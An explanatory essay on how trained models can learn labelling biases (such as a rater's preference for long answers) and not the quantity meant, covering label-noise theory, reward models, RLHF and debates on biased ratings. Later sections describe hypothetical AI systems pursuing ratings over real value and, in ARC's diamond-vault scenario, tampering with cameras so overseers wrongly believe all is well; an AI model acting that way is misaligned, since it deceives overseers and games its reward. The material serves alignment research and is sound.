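# Models that learn the measurement process instead of the quantity it measures

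## What it means to learn the measurement process

Machine-learning models usually learn from labels, which are recorded values that stand for something people care about, such as a patient's disease, the shape of a protein or the quality of an answer. An instrument, hospital, piece of software or person produces each label and introduces patterns of its own. A model trained to predict the labels may learn what they stand for, the patterns introduced by whatever produced them, or a mixture of both, and its accuracy on the labels often does not show which it has learned.

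Suppose a company wants a model that scores answers to questions by quality. It hires a rater to go through several thousand pairs of answers, each pair to the same question, and pick the better answer in each. She is careful, but she likes long answers, and when two are about equally good she nearly always picks the longer. The company trains a model on her choices. The model predicts her choices well, even on new pairs, but the score it computes is close to a word count. The training worked as intended, because the task was to predict her choices and length predicts them. This example is invented, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of several known biases in such models, alongside extra paragraphs and exclamation marks.

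### Notation, and two kinds of error

Let *x* be the input to the model, *q* the target quantity (what the label should stand for) and *y* the label. For the rater, *x* is the question together with its two answers, *q* is the real difference in quality between them, and *y* records which one she picked. The measurement process is everything that turns *q* into *y*:

y = M(q, x, u)

M must depend on *q* for the measurement to be useful. It also depends on *x*, because features of the input other than *q* can affect the result, as length affects the rater. The last term, *u*, covers circumstances that are not reflected in the input, such as a rater's fatigue or a flicker in a detector. An explicit function for M is called a forward model. Physicists can write one for many instruments, but nobody can write one for a human rater.

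*Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a study of how people and algorithms make decisions together, points out that people reason about things they cannot observe directly (disease status, the toxicity of a comment, future job performance), while predictive models target whatever proxy labels existing datasets contain. This difference makes the gap between *q* and *y* easy to overlook.

Metrology, the science of measurement, divides error into two parts. JCGM, the international committee behind the field's standard vocabulary, defines systematic error as the component that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" across repeated measurements. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, with an average generally assumed to be zero.

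For a trained model the line falls in a slightly different place, because the model has only *x* to go on. Systematic error, in the sense that matters here, is the part of the label error that *x* predicts. Random error is the remainder, which *x* does not predict and which averages to zero over many examples. In symbols:

y = q + b(x) + ε

Here b(x) is the average of y − q over all cases with input *x*, and ε is whatever is left over. (For comparisons and yes-or-no labels the subtraction is not literal, but one can split the error in the probability of each label the same way.)

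The two definitions can disagree. Suppose three people mark essays out of ten, one always a point too low, one always a point too high and one accurately. The harsh marker would make the same error on a second grading of the same essay, so a metrologist would call the error systematic. But if the essays are assigned to markers at random and nothing in an essay reveals who marked it, the model cannot predict the missing point, and for training purposes the error is random. If the harsh marker instead grades all the chemistry essays, the error becomes systematic for training too, and the model can learn it as a fact about chemistry. Random error tends to cancel over many examples, under conditions that must be proved separately, while the systematic error b(x) is as learnable as *q*. People can correct a systematic error once they know its size, but finding the size takes a reference measurement,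 meaning a second, better or independent measurement of the same quantity, and many training sets don't include one.

### Three routes into a model

The measurement process can enter a model through the labels, through the inputs, or through the choice of cases.

A model most simply learns the measurement process when its labels err in a predictable direction. For example, a thermometer on a sunny wall reads several degrees high on clear afternoons. A model trained to predict its readings from satellite pictures of cloud will learn to add those degrees whenever the sky is clear.

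A trace is a mark that the measurement process leaves in the model's input, *x*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) recounts the case of a skin-lesion classifier that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink in the photograph records a doctor's opinion, which may rest on information the photograph lacks. Even if every label in such a dataset were correct, the model would still fail in a clinic where it gets photographs taken before a doctor has marked the lesion.

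The remaining route is selection, or which cases people choose to measure. Doctors might order a certain blood test mainly for patients who already look ill. A model can then predict illness from the fact that the test was ordered, whatever the result.

Selection also limits what a model can learn from labels. If *s* equals 1 for measured cases and 0 for the rest, all training examples have *s* = 1, and the relation between *x* and *q* may be different where *s* = 0. Teams that collect human ratings select cases deliberately. Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that they generally want raters to compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models have different patterns in their output. The labels then provide little information about other kinds of answers.

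In practice the routes overlap. Suppose one of two hospitals over-diagnoses pneumonia. If the X-rays from both looked alike, a model could not tell which diagnoses to inflate. But if each hospital's scanner gives its images a recognisable style, that style is a trace the model can use to predict the error. So a description of the labels alone cannot establish whether their errors are systematic, because that depends on what else is in the input.

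### Training, loss and new data

Supervised training means fitting a function to labelled examples. The model is a function *f* with adjustable numbers inside it, often billions of them, and f(x) is its prediction. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction according to how far it lies from the label; squared error, (f(x) − y)², is a common choice. Training adjusts the numbers, usually in many small steps, so that the average penalty falls. What it tries to minimise is

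R(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the training distribution

where the training distribution is the source from which the examples come. The expression contains *x*, *y* and *f*. It does not contain *q*.

A model could score well by memorising its training examples, so developers test it on a held-out set, a random portion of the data that they kept out of training. Good performance there shows that the model generalises, meaning that it has found a pattern that extends to new examples. D'Amour and colleagues describe this check as a kind of contract, a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same distribution.

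The guarantee covers only *y*. The held-out labels came from the same measurement process as the training labels, with the same systematic errors, the same traces in the inputs and the same selection. If the company with the long-answer rater sets aside a thousand of her pairs and tests the word-counting model on them, the model will pass, because she prefers long answers in those pairs too. The problem shows up only on data from elsewhere, where the rater is different or the ink is missing, and a standard held-out test doesn't include such data.

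### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

The company's scoring model is a reward model, which is trained to predict raters' judgments so that its score can guide the training of another model. Developers commonly build one by adding a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a question and an answer.

Raters seldom supply such numbers directly and instead compare pairs of answers. In some early work at Anthropic, raters placed each pair on an eight-point preference scale, but the developers reduced the result to a binary signal before training, according to Lambert. The preferred answer may still be a poor one, because raters only judge whether it is better than the alternative.

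To get from comparisons to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as p = exp(r), where *r* can be any number, gives the usual form:

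P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, four points 98%.

Training then looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices probable. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which comes to 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Only the gap counts. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a question changes no probability and no loss, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

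It is worth running the long-answer rater through this formula. Let q(A) now be the quality of a single answer and L(A) its length in words, and suppose the probability that she picks A is

σ( [q(A) − q(B)] + w × [L(A) − L(B)] )

where *w* is the weight she gives to each extra word. The score r = q + w × L then reproduces her behaviour exactly. With enough varied comparisons, every score that minimises the loss equals this one up to a constant for each question. Put *w* at 0.01. An extra 200 words is now worth two points, she picks the longer of two equally good answers 88% of the time, and an answer two points worse but 200 words longer has an even chance with her.

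The annotator's occasional slips do no lasting harm here, since the formula already treats each choice as a noisy reflection of the scores. But it doesn't account for systematic error, so the term w × L goes into the reward as if it were merit. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that the scalar reward stands for whatever aspects of a response the annotator is using, on the distribution of sampled responses. Lambert's list of such aspects in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* includes helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison.

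Developers mostly want reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which in its basic form has three steps. They train a language model to follow instructions. They collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Then they let the language model write answers to a fresh set of prompts, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT inherited, the reward model drew on about 33,000 prompts and the last step on about 31,000. The objective in that step is

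maximise: average of r − β × KL(current model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. RLHF is now one step in post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

In the final step, the language model trains against *r* without any rater, so if *r* contains w × L, longer answers earn more reward whether or not they are better. The KL penalty limits how far training can push the model toward longer answers, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that it does not directly address errors in the reward model.

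### Same labels, different models

If the better answer in a set of comparisons is always the longer one, a reward model that scores quality and one that counts words will produce identical rankings. Real data can come close to this. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at different intended levels of quality, and in 99.3% of its original comparisons the longer output was the one intended to be better. Human judges picked the intended output in 66.9% of comparisons, so a word counter would have scored higher than they did on the usual test of recognising quality.

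A correlation between length and score does not always indicate bias, because a judge that rewards completeness would produce one, as would a judge that counts words. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six of its judges, at median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But the answers came from two families of writer, averaging about 230 and 520 characters, whose mean scores were nearly the same, at 0.875 and 0.868. Within a question, the longer answers covered more of what the rubric required.

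A model tracks the target quantity to the extent that its output changes when only *q* changes, and it tracks the measurement process to the extent that its output changes with features that affect the label while *q* stays constant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies this idea to school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be padded and remain correct. If the padding alone makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer, the model has a length bias.

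Models that score equally on the usual tests can behave differently in use. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using the same data but different random seeds. Accuracy on held-out data barely varied. The largest models averaged 71.4% on comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They then had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers to a prompt. Two models that differed in the seed of their pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, chose different answers more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. Some of those disagreements may have been between answers of nearly equal merit. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers markedly lower than the model that had chosen them, which is harder to explain by near-ties.

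Tyre and Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, extend the question to AI systems that plan towards goals. Wentworth expects a system trained hard on human ratings to end up pursuing the rating process itself, because wherever ratings and real value differ during training, the system is rewarded according to the ratings. Tyre is less sure, and suggests that simpler concerns, such as not hurting people, might form before the system has a detailed picture of how its ratings are produced. Neither offers an experiment, and a system with goals is much more than a function that scores answers. But Wentworth also argues, in a point that applies to both, that even if the raters knew everything and never erred, "what is good" and "what gets a good rating" would match throughout training, so the data could not determine which one is learned.

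Two models can therefore agree on every training label, and on every held-out label from the same source, even if one has learned the quantity and the other has learned the process that recorded it. Their predictions differ only when the record differs from the quantity, as it might for a short, excellent answer or a melanoma with no ink around it. Which of the two models training produces depends on properties of the labels, the inputs and the training itself.

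## Which labelling errors average out and which are learned

A large training set usually contains many nearly identical inputs whose labels disagree. The loss function determines which single answer does best across them. Under squared error, the best answer is the average of the labels. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it is the frequency of each label. Random errors cancel in an average, but systematic errors remain.

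### Squared error and the average label

Take all the cases that share one input *x*, and suppose the model predicts the number *c* for them. Write E[y | x] for their average label and Var(y | x) for the variance of the labels around that average. The expected penalty is then

E[(c − y)² | x] = (c − E[y | x])² + Var(y | x)

There is no cross term because deviations from an average sum to zero. The prediction affects only the first term, which vanishes when c = E[y | x]. And since y = q + b(x) + ε, where ε averages to zero,

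E[y | x] = q(x) + b(x)

Here q(x) is the average of the target quantity over cases with input x. If the input fully determines the quantity, q(x) equals the quantity.

So the best predictor contains all of the systematic error and none of the random error. With limited data, a model only approximates it. If the random errors have standard deviation σ, the mean of *n* independent labels for one input typically differs from q(x) + b(x) by about σ/√n, so a hundred times as many labels makes the difference ten times smaller. In practice, models pool labels from similar inputs, which complicates the arithmetic, but more data still moves them towards q + b rather than *q*.

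Suppose raters add half a point to an answer's score for every 100 words, regardless of content. Ratings of the same answer vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points. Answer A has a true quality of 6 and is 100 words long, so its ratings average 6.5. Answer B has a true quality of 5 and is 500 words long, so its ratings average 7.5.

If the scatter follows a bell curve, a model with only four ratings of each answer would rank B first about 76% of the time. In the other 24%, chance would put A, the better answer, first. With 100 ratings of each, A would come first about once in 5,000 attempts. The extra ratings average out the random error, which was the only thing that could make the model rank the answers correctly.

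Choosing between models by their error on held-out ratings favours a model that has learned the raters' length bonus over one that predicts true quality, because the held-out ratings also contain the bonus. If half of all answers have 100 words and half have 500, the bonus is 0.5 or 2.5 points. A model that predicted the raters' average exactly would then have a mean squared error of 4, all of it from the scatter in the ratings. A model that gave the true quality of every answer would have an error of 7.25, or 5 if the developers added the average bonus of 1.5 points to all its scores.

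### When the model cannot see what the error depends on

Suppose the model receives only some features *z* of each answer, and length is not among them. Its best prediction is then E[q | z] + E[b | z], so it learns whatever part of the length bonus *z* predicts. The rest of the bonus acts as random error, like the harshness of the marker who received essays at random. If *z* predicts none of the bonus, the model adds the same 1.5 points to every answer, which does not affect the ranking.

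But features are rarely so unrelated. Suppose the model's input includes whether an answer has headings, and 80% of answers with headings are long, against 20% of those without. Then the average bonus is 2.1 points with headings and 0.9 without. The model learns to give 1.2 points for headings, even though in this example the raters don't care about headings and headings are unrelated to quality. Deleting length from the input has replaced the length bias with a weaker, less obvious bias toward headings.

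A model may also receive the relevant information but be unable to use it. If a model can represent only certain functions, training finds the one closest to q + b in average squared distance. For example, a model that uses only word counts cannot learn that raters favour answers with the conclusion first, unless the counts happen to indicate where the conclusion is. It also cannot distinguish a well-ordered argument from a jumbled one. Restricting the model helps only when it can still represent the quantity but not the error, and larger models can represent more of both.

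### Classes and the most common label

Cross-entropy applies when the model outputs a probability for each class. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded label. If P is the actual distribution of labels at an input and *p* is the model's output there, the average penalty is

−Σ P(k) log p(k) = H(P) + KL(P, p)

The first term, the entropy of the labels, measures how mixed they are and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, which is zero only when *p* equals P. The best model therefore reproduces the frequencies of all the labels, including the wrong labels.

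Suppose a labeller of handwritten digits records a random 20% of the 1s as 7s and labels everything else correctly. The best model then gives every image of a 1 an 80% probability of being a 1 and a 20% probability of being a 7, for an average penalty of 0.50. A model that gave 99% to the correct digit and 1% to 7 would have a higher average penalty, 0.93.

Most classifiers, though, report only the most probable class. By that standard the best model is still perfect while *s* is below one half, because it calls every 1 a 1. At exactly one half the two answers tie, and above that the model calls every 1 a 7. Its accuracy on 1s drops from 100% to zero, and its overall accuracy on ten equally common digits drops to 90%. The held-out labels would again not reveal the failure, because at *s* = 0.6 the answer "7" matches 60% of the labels on those images and the answer "1" matches only 40%.

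The systematic error was already in the model's probabilities. A program that sampled its answers from those probabilities, as language models often do, would misread a fifth of the 1s at s = 0.2.

With more classes, correct labels can be a small minority and still be more common than any single wrong label. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) defines symmetric noise as noise that keeps the correct label with probability 1 − η and divides η equally among the other K − 1 classes. The correct label is then more likely than any other as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. Priebe and colleagues (2022) show in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain neural networks can tolerate symmetric noise up to the theoretical threshold.

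The reward model trained on the long-answer rater's choices is an example with two classes. She usually prefers an answer that is two points worse if it is 300 words longer, so a perfectly trained reward model ranks that answer first.

### Training with a hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how well networks could learn when most labels were wrong. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α noisy examples for each, so the amount of good data never fell. In the basic version they drew each noisy label uniformly from all the classes, so some were right by chance. The test labels were clean.

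On MNIST, a convolutional network (a standard design for images) reached 91% accuracy at α = 100, where about 11 labels in 101 were correct and each wrong digit had about 10. A 101-layer network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 at α = 10. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network ranked the correct class among its top five answers 70% of the time at α = 5. The simplest network tested on MNIST, a perceptron, reached only 40% accuracy at α = 100.

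Most of these runs reused the same images, each with its correct label once and random labels the other times. When Rolnick and colleagues used new images instead of repeated ones, starting from 2,500 correctly labelled digits, they got essentially the same results. This suggests that the results didn't depend on errors averaging out over repeated copies of an image.

Uniform noise is the easy case. In a second experiment, the team kept α at 20 and used a parameter δ to bias the noise towards particular wrong digits. At δ = 0 the noise was uniform, so the correct digit made up about 3 labels in 21 and each wrong digit about 2. At δ = 1 the most frequent wrong digit was as common as the correct one. The team tried favouring digits that a network easily confuses with the correct one, digits that it seldom confuses with the correct one, and digits in random order.

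Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ came near 1, then fell steeply. The choice among the three orders made little difference, although random order lowered accuracy slightly more than favouring confusable digits did. Rolnick and colleagues concluded that networks can tolerate biased noise as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any other. The experiment stopped at a tie, so no wrong label was ever more common than the right one. The noise also depended only on the digit's class, not on the particular image.

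A third experiment suggests what happens when the input reveals which labels are bad. The team diluted CIFAR-10 with images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, and gave the added images random CIFAR-10 labels. Accuracy fell about half as much as when the mislabelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself. Images of pure static with random labels did no appreciable harm, however many the team added. Static looks nothing like a photograph, so a network can fit its worthless labels without changing its answers on real images.

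### Turner and Wentworth on what the experiment shows

The paper later came up in an argument about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, had claimed that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system which learned faithfully from their feedback would learn those errors too. He thought the result would be fatal if the system were powerful and pursued high ratings perfectly. Alex Turner, a researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, cited the label-noise experiments in an online discussion as evidence that the problem was not obviously lethal, since networks had generalised well even when the errors leaned towards particular classes.

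John Wentworth, who had a similar exchange with Tyre about biased ratings, drew the opposite lesson from the same results. In the biased-noise experiment, the correct label was always the most common or tied for most common. Wentworth read the chart as showing that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to only about 50% as the most frequent wrong label became as common as the correct one. The worrying cases are those where raters usually choose the wrong answer, and Wentworth argued that a network would then learn that answer. Wentworth added that the experiment was not very relevant either way.

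Turner objected that an error can be regular without being the majority response. For example, labelling 30% of the 1s as "7" is easy to describe and predict. Turner argued that if networks were prone to learning such errors, accuracy should have worsened noticeably as the errors became more frequent, but it had not.

Wentworth's answer was essentially the digit calculation above. A network trained on such labels should learn to give 7 a probability of about 30%, but reporting only the top class hides this. Accuracy would barely change until the two labels were nearly tied, fall to about 50% at the tie, and drop to nearly zero beyond it. The paper's charts show accuracy rather than the networks' probabilities, so they cannot show directly whether the networks learned the frequencies. But the calculation predicts both the flat accuracy followed by a sudden fall and the figure of about 50%.

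There is a problem with this account, which came up in the same discussion. Under uniform noise the correct label is the most common one at every value of α, so accuracy should not fall at all. It does fall. On ImageNet at α = 5, about one label in six is correct and each wrong class has less than one in a thousand, yet accuracy declined well before that point, even on the lenient top-five measure. (The objection described the correct labels as a strict majority. They are not, but they only need to outnumber each rival separately.)

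One participant suggested that the networks lacked enough data to ignore the noise, and asked whether adding noise had reduced the number of correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues held that number fixed, but their other results support the suggestion. Training adjusts a network using a batch of examples at a time. In a small batch the random labels do not cancel completely, so each adjustment goes partly in a wrong direction. Accuracy on MNIST held up better as the team raised the batch size from 32 to 256. When they simulated an infinite batch by replacing the randomly drawn labels with their exact expected effect on the loss, accuracy did not decline as α increased.

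This is good evidence that the early fall comes from incomplete averaging, at least for a small network on MNIST with uniform noise. Nobody in the exchange showed the same for ImageNet. The simulation removed two sources of randomness at once, the uneven draw of labels into the training set and the uneven draw of examples into each batch, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The number of correct labels a network needs rises roughly in proportion to α, the number of noisy labels per correct one. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the networks needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Including the noisy examples, the training set grew from about 22,000 to 510,000. A rough calculation gives the same proportion. With *n* correct labels, the lead of the right answers grows with *n*, while chance imbalances among the αn noisy labels grow with √(αn). The ratio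 of the two is √(n/α), which stays constant only if *n* rises in proportion to α. The measured requirement rose slightly faster than that.

Turner and Wentworth were each partly right on the narrower question. Turner's point holds for errors that stay in the minority on every kind of input, provided the system acts only on its top answer. Mathematically, Wentworth is right once an error becomes the most common response, but this experiment did not test that case.

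### Errors that fall on particular inputs

A model learns whichever label is most common for each input, so the overall share of wrong labels doesn't determine which errors it learns. In the digit example, suppose the labeller makes no random errors but always reads a 1 with a long stroke at the top as a 7. If a fifth of the 1s have that stroke, the labels contain exactly as many errors as before, but the model that best predicts the labels now gets all of those 1s wrong.

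| Share of 1s labelled 7 | Accuracy on 1s if the errors fall at random | Accuracy on 1s if they fall on a recognisable group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 80% | 0% | 20% |

Errors concentrated in a recognisable group are harmful from the start, although less harmful than random errors after the halfway point. Averaging cannot remove them because the labels within the group are consistent with each other.

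*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) observes that the chance of a labelling error often depends on the individual input, which symmetric and purely class-dependent noise models do not account for. Medical images are a standard example, since people misread a blurry X-ray more easily than a sharp one. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) considers such input-dependent noise a better model of real annotation errors. Researchers commonly simulate it by giving each image an error probability based on its features and using randomly drawn directions in feature space to choose the wrong class. The 2025 benchmark instead generates wrong labels from a model's predictions and uncertainty to make them more realistic.

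*Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) tested whether labelling errors fall repeatedly on the same items, using data made up of items connected by links. It corrupted the labels ten times with uniform noise and ten times with errors from a language model, then counted how often each item was mislabelled. The errors from uniform noise did not concentrate on particular items, while the language model's errors hit the same items again and again. If a team labels everything twice to clean its data, the second label will therefore often repeat the mistake in the first.

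The same study found that trained models were less certain about the items that noise corrupted most often, which might help a team find them. Many of those items probably lie near the border between classes, where both people and models tend to be uncertain. However, uncertainty won't reveal a mistake that a labeller makes on every example of some recognisable kind, because the model that minimises cross-entropy predicts the wrong label with full confidence.

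Theory has mostly excluded that case by assumption. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) lists the standard models for two-class problems. Random classification noise has one error rate for all inputs. Massart noise lets the rate vary by input but caps it below one half. Tsybakov noise lets the rate approach one half, but only for a limited part of the data. In all of these models, the correct label is more likely than the wrong one unless the two are equally likely. A guarantee proved under them therefore does not cover a rater who reliably prefers the longer of two answers when the shorter one is better.

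### What the labels alone cannot settle

Even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of the average label m(x) for every input, a developer could not determine the target quantity q(x) from the data alone. For any function *b*, setting q(x) = m(x) − b(x) makes q(x) and b(x) add up to m(x). With the same random error, every choice of *b* therefore produces exactly the same inputs and labels, so the pairs (x, y) give no reason to prefer one choice over another. An average rating of 7.5 for a long answer could mean a quality of 5 and a bonus of 2.5, or a quality of 7.5 and no bonus. Likewise, if labellers call some shape a 7 in 60% of cases, it may be a 1 that they misread 60% of the time or a 7 that they misread 40% of the time.

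A developer has to make a further assumption to choose between them. The usual one, often unstated, is that *b* is zero, or that the most common label is correct. Another is that quality and error depend on different features. For example, if padding an answer changes its length but not its quality, the change in its average rating measures the length bonus, up to a constant that applies to all answers. This assumption fails if the padding makes the answer worse or adds something useful.

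For yes-or-no labels, an assumption can concern the error rates. Let π(x) be the probability that the true answer is yes, ρ₊(x) the chance that a labeller turns a true yes into a no, and ρ₋(x) the chance of the opposite mistake. Then

P(label is yes | x) = ρ₋(x) + [1 − ρ₋(x) − ρ₊(x)] × π(x)

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 at every input. A yes label is then always more likely when the truth is yes than when it is no, so the labels are informative at each input, not only on average.

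This condition does not determine the true probability, π(x). If 40% of the labels for some input are yes, the true answer may be a certain yes that labellers miss 60% of the time, or the true probability may be 40% with no labelling errors. A developer who knows the error rates can solve the equation for π(x), and many noise-correction methods rely on some version of that step. A developer can also work out the rates from the labels if the rates are the same for all inputs and the data include some certain yeses and some certain noes. The highest frequency of yes labels is then 1 − ρ₊ and the lowest is ρ₋. This method does not work if the rates vary freely with the input.

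A reference measurement supplies the missing information more directly. If its own errors average to zero at every input, the average gap between label and reference is b(x). This condition is hard to meet, and a second set of labels from a similar source may not meet it. Suppose one group of raters adds 0.5 points per 100 words and another adds 0.3. Comparing their scores reveals the 0.2-point difference, but the 0.3 points that both groups add are still mistaken for quality.

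## Two rules that fit the same labels, and which one training finds

In his 2015 essay "Two Kinds of Generalization", the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two machines that label videos. One predicts the label a human would assign. The other works out what the video shows, using a model that connects descriptions with videos roughly as a person's mental model does. The two give the same answers on ordinary videos of apples. Christiano's test case is a video that contains only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A person might take the money, so the first machine might answer "apple". The second probably wouldn't, because the video shows no apple.

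The first machine reasons about the labeller, while the second reasons the way the labeller does. The bribe can make them give different answers even if the labeller made no mistakes in training, since a person who labelled a million videos correctly might still accept $100 to mislabel the next one.

Christiano suggested that the outcome of a search depends on what counts as simple. A search for simple Turing machines, which are idealised computer programs, would tend to find the rule that predicts the labeller, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the other rule. A program's length does not depend on how long it runs, so a short program could in principle simulate a labeller in great detail, even if this took an enormous amount of computation. A circuit needs a separate component for every operation, so a long simulation requires a large circuit. A simulation of someone recognising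 an apple has to include the recognising along with much else about the person, so it would tend to need a larger circuit than recognising the apple alone.

A neural network resembles a circuit in that it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. But a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning runs the same network thousands of times, which makes it more like a program. Training also starts from one large network and adjusts it in small steps, rather than searching through all networks for the smallest.

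### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), develops the problem further with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

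To predict footage from a camera that someone has tampered with, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on scenes where a weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything and answer confidently.

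Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's calculations and puts them into human terms. The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the matching description. The human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. If a robber leaves a perfect fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is still there.

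A mistake in the training answers favours the simulator, which reproduces the mistake and so gets a lower loss. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that we should expect such mistakes in practice, because labels are contaminated, code has bugs, and the behaviour an engineer imagines would score best probably isn't the behaviour that does. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside to study a harder case, in which every training answer is correct. Both reporters then have exactly the same loss, so something other than the labels must determine which one training finds.

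Simplicity might favour the translator. It only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of human beliefs and how they depend on each other. But the model of human beliefs has a fixed size, and the predictor can keep growing. If the predictor works in terms of low-level physics, the translator might have to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, solid bodies and finally people, to say how many people are in the room. Past some point the translation is more complicated than the simulation. ARC says the core difficulty is learning this map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

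Developers could also penalise computation. The simulator has to reconstruct a person's view of the whole scene to answer even one question, while the translator may be able to look up a result the predictor has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues found this idea more hopeful, but it works only if simulation takes enough computation on the training questions. If the human's reasoning on those questions is easy to imitate, translating from a large predictor could again take more computation than simulating the human.

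Another of their proposals penalizes a reporter for waiting for later results. A predictor that works through events in order will calculate the theft before the final footage, so the penalty should favour a reporter that bases its answer on the theft itself. This can fail if a robber rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, although the theft hasn't happened yet. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can finish before an honest one.

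Comparing answers across scenes could expose the simulator too. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a person could see it, that is suspicious. But a more elaborate simulator might give consistent answers, and its complexity might again depend on the human model and not on the size of the predictor.

These counterexamples are worst cases by design. In ARC's method, one side proposes a training strategy and the other tries to describe a situation in which it fails, however unlikely. A successful counterexample shows that the strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but is little evidence of how often it would fail in practice. The researchers were fairly optimistic. They thought several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of the problem, and Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

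### How much a few mistakes matter

Minimum description length, a standard version of Occam's razor, makes the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy precise. It adds the number of bits needed to write down a rule to the number needed to record where the labels depart from it. By this measure, the best rule is the one with the smallest total.

Suppose the labels are yes-or-no answers, 1% of them are wrong, and the input fully determines which ones. A rule that always gives the true answer has to list the exceptions, which costs about 0.08 bits per label on average. A rule that predicts the labeller perfectly has no exceptions. If it takes C more bits to write down, it wins once the number of labels exceeds

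C / 0.08

The break-even point is about 12 million labels if the labeller's rule needs a million extra bits, and about 12,000 if it needs only 1,000. These sizes are invented, but they show why pretraining matters. A language model has been trained on a lot of text by people who were mistaken, so predicting a labeller's mistakes may take little extra description. Pretraining also makes true answers easier to describe, and this example doesn't show which rule benefits more.

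Careful labelling helps up to a point. With an error rate of 0.1%, encoding the exceptions takes about 0.011 bits per label, and the second break-even point rises from 12,000 labels to about 88,000. If the labels contain no predictable errors, more data never gives the labeller's rule an advantage. But if that rule is also the shorter one, as in ARC's counterexample with the huge predictor, it has the advantage from the start.

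Many rules lie between the truth and a full model of the labeller. For the rater who likes long answers, one such rule is "quality, plus a small bonus for length". If the bonus takes 50 bits to describe and accounts for the same 1% of labels, including it shortens the total description once there are more than about 600 labels. So a model can pick up a rater's habits long before it contains anything like a simulation of the rater. A length bias in a reward model is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the raters themselves.

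### Yudkowsky's item 20 and Wentworth's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that the best predictor of human answers is a psychological theory that includes people's predictable mistakes. He calls this "a fact about the territory, not the map", meaning that it concerns the data and holds whatever system does the learning. This claim about human feedback, which figured in the dispute over label noise, is item 20 in his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal.

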